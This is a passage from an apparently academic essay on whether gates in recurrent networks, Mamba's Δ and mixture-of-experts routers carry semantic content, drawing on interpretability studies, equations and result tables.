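y_t &= U_h(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + W_h x_t + b_h\\
h_t &= z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tanh(y_t)
\end{aligned}$$

A high update gate $z_t$ keeps the old memory, although some papers use the opposite convention. The reset gate $r_t$ scales the old memory used to compute the candidate, so when $r_t$ is 0, the candidate depends only on the current input.

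### From gate values to memory spans

If a forget gate stays at a constant value $f$, a stored number shrinks to $f^n$ of its original size after $n$ steps. A common measure of memory is the time this takes to reach $1/e$, or about 37%. Solving $f^n = e^{-1}$ gives

$$n = -\frac{1}{\ln f}$$

A gate of 0.5 gives a memory span of 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5, and 0.99 gives 99.5. Small changes near 1 therefore have a large effect on how long the memory lasts. Raising the gate from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the span about ten times as long, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 adds about one step.

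The values of a trained gate vary from step to step, and the share of the memory that survives is their product. Over two steps, gate values of 0.5 and 0.5 keep a quarter of the memory, while values of 0.99 and 0.01 keep less than 1%, even though both pairs have the same average.

The formula also leaves out two indirect routes by which the old memory affects the new one. For a GRU with a single unit, the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$ is the sum of $z_t$, an effect through the candidate, and an effect through the gate, which also depends on the old memory. The last effect is proportional to $h_{t-1} - \tanh(y_t)$, so the gate makes more difference when the old memory and the candidate are further apart, as with the selector that chose between two numbers.

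### Slow modes and fixed points

Can and colleagues analyzed these derivatives in large networks with random weights. They calculated the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every unit's new state with respect to every unit's old state. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which one step multiplies a particular pattern of disturbance. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks to about 37% of its original size in 9.5 steps, and one with an eigenvalue above 1 grows. Patterns with eigenvalues close to 1 last for a long time and are called slow modes.

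The update gate produces slow modes when the weights feeding it vary widely, because this pushes its values towards 0 or 1. In the extreme case, without biases, half of a GRU's update gates keep their memory completely and about half of the eigenvalues equal 1. The forget gate has a similar effect in an LSTM. The reset gate controls the size of the largest eigenvalue. It also changes the number of fixed points, which are states the network stays in once it reaches them. For recurrent weights of moderate strength, increasing the variation in the reset gate's weights can turn a network with one fixed point at zero into one with many unstable fixed points and chaotic activity. In an LSTM, the largest eigenvalue depends mostly on the input and output gates.

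The GRU's update gate is an unusually pure timing signal. At a fixed point the new memory equals the old, so $h = zh + (1-z)\tanh(y)$. The $z$ cancels, leaving $h = \tanh(y)$, so the update gate doesn't affect where the fixed points are. It also doesn't affect whether the fixed point at zero is stable. Can and colleagues give the stability condition as $z + (1-z)k < 1$, where $k$ is the reset gate's value times the strength of the recurrent weights, and this holds exactly when $k < 1$. With $k = 0.8$, an update gate of 0.5 gives a largest eigenvalue of 0.9, and a small disturbance dies out over about 9.5 steps. An update gate of 0.99 gives an eigenvalue of 0.998, and the disturbance takes about 500 steps to die out.

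An LSTM's forget gate affects the size of a cell's value as well as its timescale, because the input gate can stay open when the forget gate opens. If the network adds 0.1 to a cell at every step, the cell settles at $0.1/(1-f)$, which is 1 for $f = 0.9$ and 10 for $f = 0.99$. The forget gate also affects stability, since the zero state is stable when $f + k' < 1$, where $k'$ combines the input gate, the output gate and the recurrent weights. With $k' = 0.2$, the zero state is stable at $f = 0.7$ and unstable at $f = 0.9$.

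These networks were untrained, so their gates had no content on any account that derives content from training, yet the networks still had slow modes. We can therefore explain how a gate affects timing without ascribing content to it, as the thesis predicts. But the analysis ignores inputs that change over time, and Can and colleagues note that training alters the dynamics. Trained gates, which respond to particular inputs, may need a further kind of explanation.

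### Cells that track quotations and grammatical number

Early attempts to interpret LSTMs found the clearest content in the cells. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, examined models that predict text one character at a time. Some individual cells tracked line length, quotations and brackets. To remember that a quotation is open, such a cell needs gates that respond to quotation marks and otherwise preserve its value. Its forget gate could stay near 1 both inside a quotation and in ordinary text, in which case only the cell's value would distinguish the two, even though the cell needs the gate to keep that value.

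Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often gates were saturated, meaning close to 0 or 1. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) did the same for a GRU's reset gates. Several units had reset gates near 0 much of the time, so the old memory mostly had little effect on their candidates. The paper calls such results hard to interpret, but suggests that they may indicate whether a unit mainly serves as memory or processes the current input. Saturation statistics describe a gate's effects but not the inputs that open or close it, so they can't show whether it carries any content.

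The split between control and content is clearer in work on grammatical number. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", several words earlier. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found that two "number units" are mainly responsible for carrying number over long distances, and that other units, which track syntactic structure, partly control them. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes these syntax units as indicating when the number units should store and release number. The activity of one syntax unit followed the dependency between the main subject and its verb across various constructions.

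The number units hold the content "singular" or "plural". A syntax unit correlates with the stretch of text over which the network needs that information, and helps determine how long the number units keep it. The equations suggest that it does this largely through the number units' gates, which determine what a cell stores and reveals. A syntax unit is therefore a control signal in this role, but there is a stronger case for saying that it also has content than there is for a gate. If it switched off before the verb arrived, we would naturally say that the network had misjudged where the dependency ended. A sceptic could still reply that the unit only correlates with the dependency and doesn't represent it. Either way, the gates can respond to the syntax unit without duplicating any content it has.

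### Phoneme boundaries

Gate activations can correlate closely with events in the input. In *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Chung and Lee (2017) trained recurrent networks to reproduce recorded speech without labelled phoneme boundaries. They averaged the activations of each type of gate over all 32 units in a layer and marked a boundary wherever this average rose sharply from one frame to the next. They scored the results with the R-value, which penalises marking too many boundaries.

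The GRU's update gate scored 82.5, slightly better than a conventional clustering method at 81.6, and its reset gate scored 78.9. In the LSTM, the forget gate scored 79.2, the input gate 70.8 and the output gate 62.0. The output gate did no better than marking a boundary every 80 milliseconds regardless of the audio, which scored 62.2.

This strong correlation doesn't show what the gates did to the memory at the boundaries. Wang and colleagues report that the GRU's gates rose and fell much like the LSTM's forget gate. In their equations, the update gate multiplies the new candidate, so raising it overwrites the memory, whereas raising the forget gate preserves the memory. Either the two networks treated boundaries in opposite ways or the code used the other GRU convention. The boundary detector would work equally well in both cases.

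The averaged gate signal indicated when the sound changed. Information about the sound itself had to reach the output through the hidden state, because the network's task was to reproduce the sound. Wang and colleagues didn't intervene on the gates, so the results would also fit a gate that responds to any abrupt change in sound.

### Gates as clocks

Inserting a few blanks between the items in a sequence can make a task impossible for an ordinary recurrent network to learn. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, took this as a reason to use gates. Suppose someone speeds up or slows down a model's input, within reason. If the same family of models always includes one that handles the altered input as the first model handled the original, Tallec and Ollivier call the family invariant to time warping.

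*Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) shows how this leads to a gate. Suppose a network's state $x$ moves continuously towards a candidate $\phi$, so that $dx/dt = \phi - x$. If the input runs on a warped clock $c(t)$, the chain rule multiplies the right-hand side by the clock's speed, $g = dc/dt$. Moving forward in steps of length one then gives

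$$x_{t+1} = g_t\,\phi + (1 - g_t)\,x_t$$

This has the form of the GRU's update, with $g$ in place of $1 - z$. On a blank, $g$ should be 0 so that the memory stays unchanged. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) likewise describes the gates' main purpose as matching the speed of the warp, and adds that a vector of gates can let each entry of the memory update at its own rate. However, gates can't help if the input speeds up so much that the network misses changes between samples.

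This view can be used to adapt a trained network to data that arrives at a different rate. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) does this by shifting the biases of the forget and input gates. For a constant forget gate of 0.9, doubling the memory span from 9.5 to 19 steps requires raising the gate to $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.949, by increasing the bias by 0.72.

Describing a gate as a clock gives it a standard that it can fail to meet, even though a clock speed is just the rate at which the memory changes. A gate that stays open during a blank runs too fast, and someone looking for descriptive content could say that it misrepresents how quickly the input is changing. Tallec and Ollivier's argument doesn't show that trained gates track the speed of anything, because it is about which functions a class of networks can compute. Ordinary text also has no obvious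 true speed for gates to track.

### How Mamba's Δ becomes a gate

Mamba, a recurrent architecture that Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, proposed as an alternative to the transformer, makes the connection between gates and time explicit. It is a state-space model, so it starts from differential equations for a hidden state:

$$h'(t) = A\,h(t) + B\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,h(t)$$

To apply these equations to a sequence of tokens, the model treats each input as lasting for a time $\Delta$ and solves the first equation over that interval. For a state that consists of a single number, this gives

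$$h_t = e^{\Delta A}\,h_{t-1} + \frac{e^{\Delta A} - 1}{A}\,B\,x_t$$

Earlier state-space models used the same $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ for every token. Mamba computes all three from the current token, which is why such models are called selective.

Gu and Dao prove that a GRU-like gate is a special case. Set $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, and let $\Delta = \text{softplus}(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$, where $z$ is now a linear function of the token rather than the GRU's update gate. The share of the old state that survives is

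$$e^{-\Delta} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{z}} = 1 - \sigma(z)$$

The factor that multiplies $x_t$ simplifies to $1 - e^{-\Delta}$, which is $\sigma(z)$. The update is therefore

$$h_t = (1 - \sigma(z))\,h_{t-1} + \sigma(z)\,x_t$$

Since the surviving share is $e^{-\Delta}$, the formula for memory span gives exactly $1/\Delta$.

| $z$ | $\Delta$ | Share of old state kept | Weight on new input | Span if $z$ stayed constant |
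|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.049 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 20.6 steps |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.4 steps |
| 3 | 3.049 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.3 steps |

In the full model, the state has several entries for each input channel, each with its own decay rate. An entry with rate $a$ (that is, $A = -a$) keeps $(1 - \sigma(z))^a$ of its old value. By default, Gu and Dao start training with rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a single gate value produces a range of timescales. With 16 entries and $z = -3$, for example, the slowest entry keeps 95% of its value and the fastest keeps 46%.

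### Why B and C are different

$\Delta$ appears in both terms of the update, so it sets the balance between the previous state and the current token. $B$ affects only what the current token adds to the state, and $C$ affects only what the model reads from that state.

Suppose the state has two entries and the input is 5. Ignoring $\Delta$, a $B$ of (1, 0) writes the 5 into the first entry and a $B$ of (0, 1) writes it into the second. A later $C$ of (1, 0) reads only the first entry. If the model writes with (1, 0) and reads with (0, 1), it gets 0, however well the gate has preserved the 5. $B$ and $C$ therefore work like addresses. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the keys and queries of attention. If control is a role, they are control signals too, because they affect where a payload is stored and whether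 it is read out, although neither of them erases anything.

Gu and Dao tested the effect of making $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the token in language models with about 350 million parameters. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 10.93 with all three fixed. Making only $B$ depend on the token reduced it to 10.15, only $C$ to 9.98 and only $\Delta$ to 9.81, while making all three depend on the token reduced it to 8.71. Another comparison supports the idea that $B$ and $C$ are addresses, because a larger state helped much more when the token could affect where information was stored. Increasing the state from 1 to 16 entries per channel improved perplexity by just 0.07 when $B$ and $C$ were fixed, but by 1.02 when they depended on the token.

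Ordinary multiplicative gates aren't enough for this kind of selection. In one of Gu and Dao's tests, a model has to copy certain tokens that appear at irregular intervals in a sequence. A non-selective model scored 18.3%, and placing it in an architecture with ordinary gates raised this to 57.0%. Making $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the token instead, without those gates, raised the score to 97.0%. Ordinary gates act within one position, so they can't control how information passes from one token to the next.

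### Tied and independent gates

In Mamba, $\Delta$ ties erasing to writing. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) calls this complementary gating and compares it with other designs. The models read sequences of symbols from an artificial grammar and had to use context to infer which of several hidden states each symbol came from. Some tests added distractors, either random noise or ordinary symbols that couldn't come next under the grammar. The accuracies below are for models with 67 to 90 million parameters.

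| Model | Memory control | No distractors | Noise | Misplaced symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | Can't clear its memory quickly | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| GLA | Independent erasing and writing | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Tied, with fast clearing | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Mamba | Tied | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Mamba-2 | Tied | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Transformer | Attention | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

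Noise is fairly easy to ignore because it looks different from real symbols, but a misplaced symbol looks like a real one. A gate that responds to the symbol alone will therefore store it when it shouldn't. Bouhadjar and colleagues credit complementary gating for the results of Mamba and Mamba-2 on this test. However, the models also differ in other ways, such as state size. In the largest configurations, GLA's state held about 52,000 numbers, compared with 166,000 for Mamba and 332,000 for Mamba-2. Changing only the gating within one architecture would better test whether gating explains the results.

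Tying the gates also makes it harder for a network to count, because counting requires keeping the whole total and adding one to it. An LSTM can do this by holding the forget and input gates near 1 at the same time. In a network with fully tied gates, keeping 90% of the total means giving the new input a weight of only 0.1. If the input is always 1, the total goes 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, reaching 0.995 after 50 steps and levelling off at 1.

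Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, predicted on these grounds that Mamba-2 would be bad at counting. They trained models on tasks with sequences of length 128, including one based on a run of As followed by equally many Bs. On that task, Mamba-2's accuracy fell from 100% at length 128 to 24% at length 2,048. A version of xLSTM, a recent descendant of the LSTM with independent gates, still scored 89% at the longer length.

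Mamba-2's early success may be due to a learned exponent, $a$, that loosens the tie between keeping the old state and writing new input. The model keeps $(1 - \sigma(z))^a$ of the state and gives the new input a weight of softplus$(z)$. With $a = 0.01$ and $z = 0$, it would keep 99.3% of the state and still write with a weight of 0.69. Its memory would then span about 144 steps, enough to count approximately at length 128 but not at length 2,048. Checking the trained values of $a$ would show whether the models used this solution.

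Counting also reverses the usual roles of gate and payload. If the candidate, which is the payload in an LSTM, is always 1 and the forget gate is fully open, the cell holds the sum of the input gate's past values. Because the candidate never varies, the input gate supplies the content and no longer acts as a control signal.

### Why Mamba forgets a phone number

The most detailed evidence about what a trained gate responds to comes from *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026), a study of Mamba's failures at retrieval. It uses a task in which the fixed size of Mamba's memory, the usual explanation for these failures, shouldn't matter. The model is given a person's name, then a phonebook, and has to output that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model could in principle ignore all the other entries. Mamba still did badly on long phonebooks. Putting the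 word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model.

Yarden and colleagues then ran an interchange intervention on the gates. They recorded $\Delta$ for the ten digits of the correct number while the model processed the phonebook with the flag, then inserted those values while it processed the same phonebook without the flag. Accuracy rose almost to the level measured with the flag. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the level measured without the flag.

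The swap is large, involving about 72,000 gate values for ten digits, because the model has 56 layers with 128 gates each. The two phonebooks also contained the same number, so the swap alone can't rule out that the gate values carried information about the digits. A second intervention makes this unlikely. Yarden and colleagues multiplied the gate values from the unflagged phonebook by a constant, and accuracy was nearly perfect with a large constant and very low with a small one. Writing the digits more strongly was therefore enough for the model to succeed, without a new pattern of gate values.

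That account fully describes what the gates do in this task without using content, but it doesn't explain why the gates were too weak without the flag. To find out, Yarden and colleagues trained probes to tell the right entry from the others. A probe on the token's vector could do this after one or two layers with the flag, but its accuracy took nearly ten layers to level off without it. Probes on the gates needed several more layers in both cases. Swapping the gates in more and more layers showed that the early and middle layers mattered most, so the gates often reflected relevance only after the layers where storing the number would have helped.

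In some of these important layers, the probe could already identify the right entry perfectly from the token's vector, but the gates didn't yet reflect this information. Each gate is little more than a linear function of that vector, so its weights must have been responding to something else in it.

### Steering state-space models

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to improve state-space models without retraining them. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba, they identified layer 20 as a bottleneck and traced much of the bottleneck to the bias in the formula for $\Delta$. They then multiplied selected activations in that layer by 5 or 2. They report that this and similar changes to other models produced an average improvement of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks.

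These results are weaker evidence about gates than they first appear. Mohan and colleagues call the selected activations "Delta-sensitive", but they chose activations that varied strongly across inputs and whose removal reduced accuracy, without varying $\Delta$ to see which ones changed. The selection was also broad, since it began with 668 of the layer's 768 activation subspaces. The intervention scaled the model's activations rather than $\Delta$. In the text, they report a gain of 17.5% on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, but their table comparing different targets gives 72.5% for both the original and the steered model. Scaling $\Delta$ directly, as Yarden and colleagues did, is a better way to learn what a gate contributes.

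### Timescale and trigger conditions

A timescale fully describes the GRU's update gate only if the gate's value is constant. If the value depends on the input, two gates can have the same timescales but very different uses. Suppose two forget gates each close on 5 of every 100 tokens, erasing the memory, and otherwise keep everything, but one closes at full stops and the other at random. Their average values and saturation statistics are the same. If a verb comes ten tokens after its subject in the same sentence, the first gate always preserves the subject, while the second preserves it only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

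The two gates differ in their trigger conditions, the circumstances in which they open and close. Real networks learn these conditions during training. Shandirasegaran and colleagues prove this for a simplified Mamba layer that learns to sort sequences into two classes. The vector of weights that determines $\Delta$ starts at zero. When the class depends on which of two features is more common, training turns this vector towards those features. When the class depends on how close together certain tokens are, training mainly pushes the vector away from irrelevant features. The gate affects memory through the same equation in both cases, but different tokens open it.

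Adding trigger conditions doesn't automatically add semantic content. A defender of the thesis can state Mamba's condition as a formula in which the gate opens further as the product of its weights and the token's vector increases. The formula is exact, but nobody can use it to predict what the gate will do with a new phonebook without knowing which entries produce such vectors. The description "it opens for the entry that the question asks about" does allow that prediction, even for names the researchers never tested, at least in the layers where the gates have begun to select that entry. It also explains why a weak gate is a failure only when it falls on the right entry.

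The content in that description may still belong to the token's vector rather than to the gate. Relevance appears in the vector first, and in some layers it is present in the vector but the gate fails to respond. Like a GRU's update gate, $\Delta$ also acts only through the memory, so no other component can use it as information about relevance. This fits the moderate version of the thesis, that the gate has no descriptive content of its own. But a researcher who described only the gate's effects would have learned that stronger writing fixes the phonebook task without learning why the writing was weak.

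## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

Unlike a recurrent gate's value, a router's input vector is also available to other components, including the chosen experts and later layers. Routers are therefore a harder test for the thesis that control signals have no content.

### What a router can read

A router's matrix has one row of weights for each expert. For example, a router with two experts might have the rows $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$ and receive the vector $h = (2, 1, 5)$. The dot product of $h$ with each row gives scores of 3 and 1, so the first expert runs if the layer selects only one. Changing the 5 to −100 doesn't affect either score, because both rows have a zero in that position.

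Ye and colleagues use this property to split the vector in any mixture-of-experts layer into two perpendicular parts. They find all the directions that the rows of the router's matrix $R$ can respond to, using a standard factorisation called singular value decomposition, and project $h$ onto them:

$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad R\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

In the example, the readable part $h^{\text{vis}}$ is $(2, 1, 0)$ and the unreadable part $h^{\text{blind}}$ is $(0, 0, 5)$. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the six models studied, the vector has 2,048 numbers and each layer has 128 experts, so the readable part covers at most 128 directions, about 6% of the space. It follows from the algebra that the unreadable part can't influence the current choice of expert, which no probe could establish.

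Ye and colleagues call the readable part control and the unreadable part content, but the readable part isn't purely control. If the 2 in the example becomes 10, the scores become 11 and 9. The first expert still leads by 2, and a softmax depends only on differences between scores, so only the second number affects the routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain how training could produce a readable direction that doesn't affect routing. They prove, for a simplified model, that a penalty for uneven use of experts makes whatever all the hidden states have in common contribute equally to every expert's score. The names "control" and "content" also assume that the readable part isn't content for the expert that processes it.

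### Predicting the next expert

Ye and colleagues trained probes on each part of the vector to predict which expert would get the highest score, both in the current layer and in the next one. The approximate accuracies were:

| Part of the vector | Current layer's expert | Next layer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 99% | 35% |
| Unreadable | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% accuracy mostly confirms the algebra, since the readable part determines the choice. The 67% accuracy shows that a probe can also decode the choice from the unreadable part, which cannot affect it. If a probe's success were enough for representation, the unreadable part would represent the choice too. The probe works there because both parts come from the same token's vector and vary together.

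The readable part must contain some information about the next choice, because 35% accuracy is well above the 1–3% expected from guessing randomly among 32 to 128 experts. Ye and colleagues, however, interpret the 35% as showing that it contains almost none. They interpret the higher accuracy for the unreadable part as evidence of a hand-off, in which experts turn content into the next layer's control signal.

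The figures could also arise even if the experts contributed little. If the next router read only the third number and the vector didn't change between layers, the readable part would go from $(2, 1, 0)$ to $(0, 0, 5)$, which have zero similarity, and the previously unreadable part would predict the next choice perfectly. Part of the apparent change in the control signal may therefore come from successive routers reading different directions of a fairly stable vector. Researchers could measure the experts' contribution by deleting their output in one layer and recording how often the next layer's choice changes.

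Ye and colleagues also claim that a few large values in the vector drive the routing. A probe that used only the 2% of dimensions with the largest typical values predicted the current expert 38–78% of the time, compared with 1–4% for a random 2%. They call these dimensions causally sufficient, but a probe can show only that they carry information about the expert. To test sufficiency, one would replace the other 98% with their average values and run the real router.

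### From single experts to paths

A single routing decision gives little information about a token, because each expert handles many kinds of token. Ye and colleagues therefore studied paths, the sequences of top-scoring experts that tokens pass through. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, they followed tokens through nine middle layers. There are about 35 trillion possible paths, and tokens that share one have the same top-scoring expert in all nine layers. One path contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name of Lenovo. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons followed different paths in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times.

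They then checked whether this structure comes from the readable part. At each of the nine layers, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters, separately for each part of the vector, and grouped the tokens that shared a cluster at every layer. In samples of ten tokens per group, groups from the readable part averaged 4.3 different tokens, and groups from the whole vector averaged 1.4. Groups from the unreadable part averaged 1.1, so they were nearly all repeats of a single token. Ye and colleagues conclude that control encodes semantic function while content preserves the word's identity.

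"Semantic" here covers shared meaning (the translations), shared category (the brand names) and differences in function within a line of text (the colons). An automated judge rated at least 95% of the groups interpretable whichever part they came from, so the figure of 4.3 measures how varied the wording is rather than how meaningful the groups are. Repeating the clustering on 32 random directions would test whether groups become more varied whenever most of the vector is missing.

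Clustering is also a form of decoding. It gives good evidence that the readable part follows meaning more closely than wording, at least in the middle layers. But a defender of the strong version of the thesis, that no control signal has content in its control role, can accept this and still deny that the signal represents what it follows.

### Forcing tokens onto a path

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested what the paths do by adding a constant to the score of one target expert per layer. This brought the expert into the selected set without editing the vector it processed. When they forced colons from type annotations onto the path for clock times in Qwen3-30B-A3B, digits rose from 8.7% to 79.2% of the characters the model wrote, compared with 1.8% on a random path.

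The outputs included strings like "188108824081", so the path made the model write digits rather than times. The effect also partly sustained itself. Forcing only the first generated token raised the share of digits to 21%, and forcing the first four raised it to 60%, presumably because digits already generated make more digits likely.

Forcing a path for a topic worked less well. Athmaram and colleagues built a path from Chinese religious words and forced neutral English prompts onto it. The probability that the next word came from a list of English religious words rose to 0.83%, about seven times the level on a random path, but the text hardly changed. A path for money raised the probability of money words more than words for any other topic. A path for nature raised the probability of religious words and slightly lowered that of nature words. The religion effect was much weaker in OLMoE,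 where the probability was 1.3 times the level on a random path. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, religious words were less likely on the religion path than on the random one.

The added constant selected an expert and also raised that expert's share of the layer's output from a typical 42% to about 96%. When the researchers set the share near its natural level, the religion experts still raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times normal. At an equal share of one eighth, the effect disappeared. Random experts didn't produce the effect at any share, so it depends on which expert runs.

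These results bear on the moderate version of the thesis, which allows control signals to have directive content, such as "write digits". For the colon, routing plausibly makes the specific contribution that Ward's test requires. Forcing each of the colon's three uses onto the path of another made the appropriate tokens 2 to 40 times as likely as a random path did. Nobody has shown that one routing signal can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours.

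Athmaram and colleagues removed one naturally chosen expert at a single layer and found no reliable loss. Other experts may have compensated, but that would show only that the model has several routes to the result, not that one routing signal directs them all. It also remains unclear whether the model needs these routes in normal use.

Experts are easier to label in a small model built for the purpose. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) gave each expert one direction to read and one to write. They judged about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists, including one for European capitals. Steering tokens towards an expert for words about time raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%, while blocking a random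 expert had no effect. That control is weak, because an expert picked at random from 1,024 would rarely have been active anyway. The labels are based on the words that each expert's output makes more likely, so they describe effects, in keeping with the thesis.

### Similar vectors, similar experts

Wang and colleagues also start from the router's linearity, but they draw a more deflationary conclusion. A linear router has to give similar scores to tokens with similar vectors:

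$$\|Rh_i - Rh_j\| \le \|R\|\,\|h_i - h_j\|$$

Here $\|R\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. They also prove a tighter bound that depends mainly on the directions in which hidden states vary most. In their view, experts specialise because of how the model arranges its hidden states, and the router adds no further specialisation.

Wang and colleagues describe similar hidden states as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, which is too strong. The vectors $(2, 1, 5)$ and $(2, 1, -100)$ are far apart but get identical scores from a router that ignores the third coordinate, and their plots include many such pairs. Similar scores also don't guarantee the same experts, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two experts that score 1.01 and 1.00.

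In a mathematics experiment, the researchers took solutions by 60 language models to 30 competition questions and ran them all through the same three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the work. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts on both divided by the number on either, so two lists of 20 with 15 in common overlap by 15/25, or 60%. Solutions to the same question by different models overlapped by about 60%, roughly the same as solutions to different questions by one model. Solutions to the same question by the same model overlapped more.

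"Semantic" here means the subject of a whole text. Expert use tracks the subject poorly, since it depends about as much on who wrote a solution as on which problem the solution solves. This doesn't contradict the findings about paths, which concern single tokens, because a total over thousands of tokens doesn't show which experts processed each one. Two solutions could send every "therefore" along the same path and still have different totals because one uses the word more often.

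The argument from geometry doesn't show that routing lacks content either. If similar vectors tend to have similar meanings, a router that follows their similarity will also follow some of their meaning. Wang and colleagues themselves conclude that specialisation is at least as hard to understand as hidden states. Geometry is also not enough to establish what experts do. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) found that the directions associated with different experts overlap heavily, but that adding lower-ranked experts still improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons. The other 15 were inconclusive.

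Researchers who follow the methodological version of the thesis, and intervene on control signals before decoding them, can still be misled if their inputs are too narrow, as they can with probes. In gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts in the later layers while the model was reading them, but the patterns diverged once it began to answer the question. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts, but it rose substantially on texts that also included answers. A researcher who tested only prompts would have concluded that the removed experts barely mattered.

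### Experts with several unrelated jobs

If paths are more meaningful than single experts, a single expert should respond to a mixture of things. Lasy and colleagues measured how varied that mixture is. For each expert, they estimated which sparse autoencoder features most affect whether the router selects it and took the top 20. They had a language model describe each feature, then grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert responded to only one subject, all its features would fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would occupy about $50 \times (1 - 0.98^{20}) = 16.6$ clusters. On average, an expert's features occupied 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. They are more alike than random features, but still closer to a random collection than to a single subject. One expert, for example, responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and spices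 and herbs.

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations for why a single expert handles a mixture of topics. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing may also contribute, because training on small batches can spread one topic over all the experts. If a batch is mostly medical text, the penalty for uneven use pushes some of it towards experts that otherwise handle something else. To the extent the second explanation is right, the mixture reflects how the model was trained more than anything in the text.

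They then combined the features into written explanations of when each expert runs. A second language model used the explanations to judge whether an expert was active in a passage. On gpt-oss-20b, the explanations had an F1 score of 0.49, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of active cases found. Lists of the tokens most often sent to each expert scored 0.30. On OLMoE, the explanations scored 0.60 and the token lists 0.34. Experts were active in 15% of the passages, so always answering "yes" would score 0.26. The token lists are barely useful by comparison, and the explanations help but leave many routing choices unexplained.

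Lasy and colleagues use "semantic" for what can be described in words about the inputs that make a router choose an expert. These trigger conditions make poor descriptive contents for a single choice. Shea rejects mixed conditions of the kind "this is a preprocessor directive or a spice" because they explain so little. However, a path through experts in several layers could have a narrower condition. If one expert handles spices and preprocessor directives and an expert in the next layer handles spices and medical conditions, perhaps only spices pass through both. Paths could then be meaningful even if individual experts are mixed, and Lasy and colleagues suggest that paths may be easier to interpret.

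These findings don't show whether an expert receives tokens that are alike or tokens that need the same processing. The difference matters for the moderate version. If spices and directives need the same operation, choosing the expert looks more like an instruction to perform it than a description of the token. Researchers could check whether both kinds of token activate the same neurons in the expert. If they activate separate neurons, the expert contains two unrelated mechanisms, and the choice of expert alone neither describes the token nor specifies the operation.

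An expert's identity carries information about its output even when the expert's subject is unclear. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with a separate small dictionary of features for each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4. It explained 0.518 of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 0.387 when they shuffled which dictionary went with which expert. Part of this gain comes from the architecture, since each expert can write to at most 704 of the layer's 2,816 dimensions and knowing which expert ran already narrows down its output. Bistras and Johnson didn't test whether people can interpret the features. Their result is about what experts produce, and it is compatible with even the strong version of the thesis.

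### Routing by lookup table

Routing can be useful without depending on meaning. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) replaced the learned router with a fixed table, or hash, set before training, that assigns each vocabulary token to one expert. They trained models with a single layer of 64 experts on Reddit discussions and compared several ways of making the table.

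| What determines the expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts, ordinary layer | 24.90 |
| Learned router | 23.65 |
| Token, assigned at random | 23.22 |
| Token, assigned to balance the load | 23.16 |
| Token, with similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Token, with similar tokens apart | 23.17 |
| Previous token | 24.16 |
| Position in the sequence | 25.07 |
| Next token, known in advance | 1.97 |

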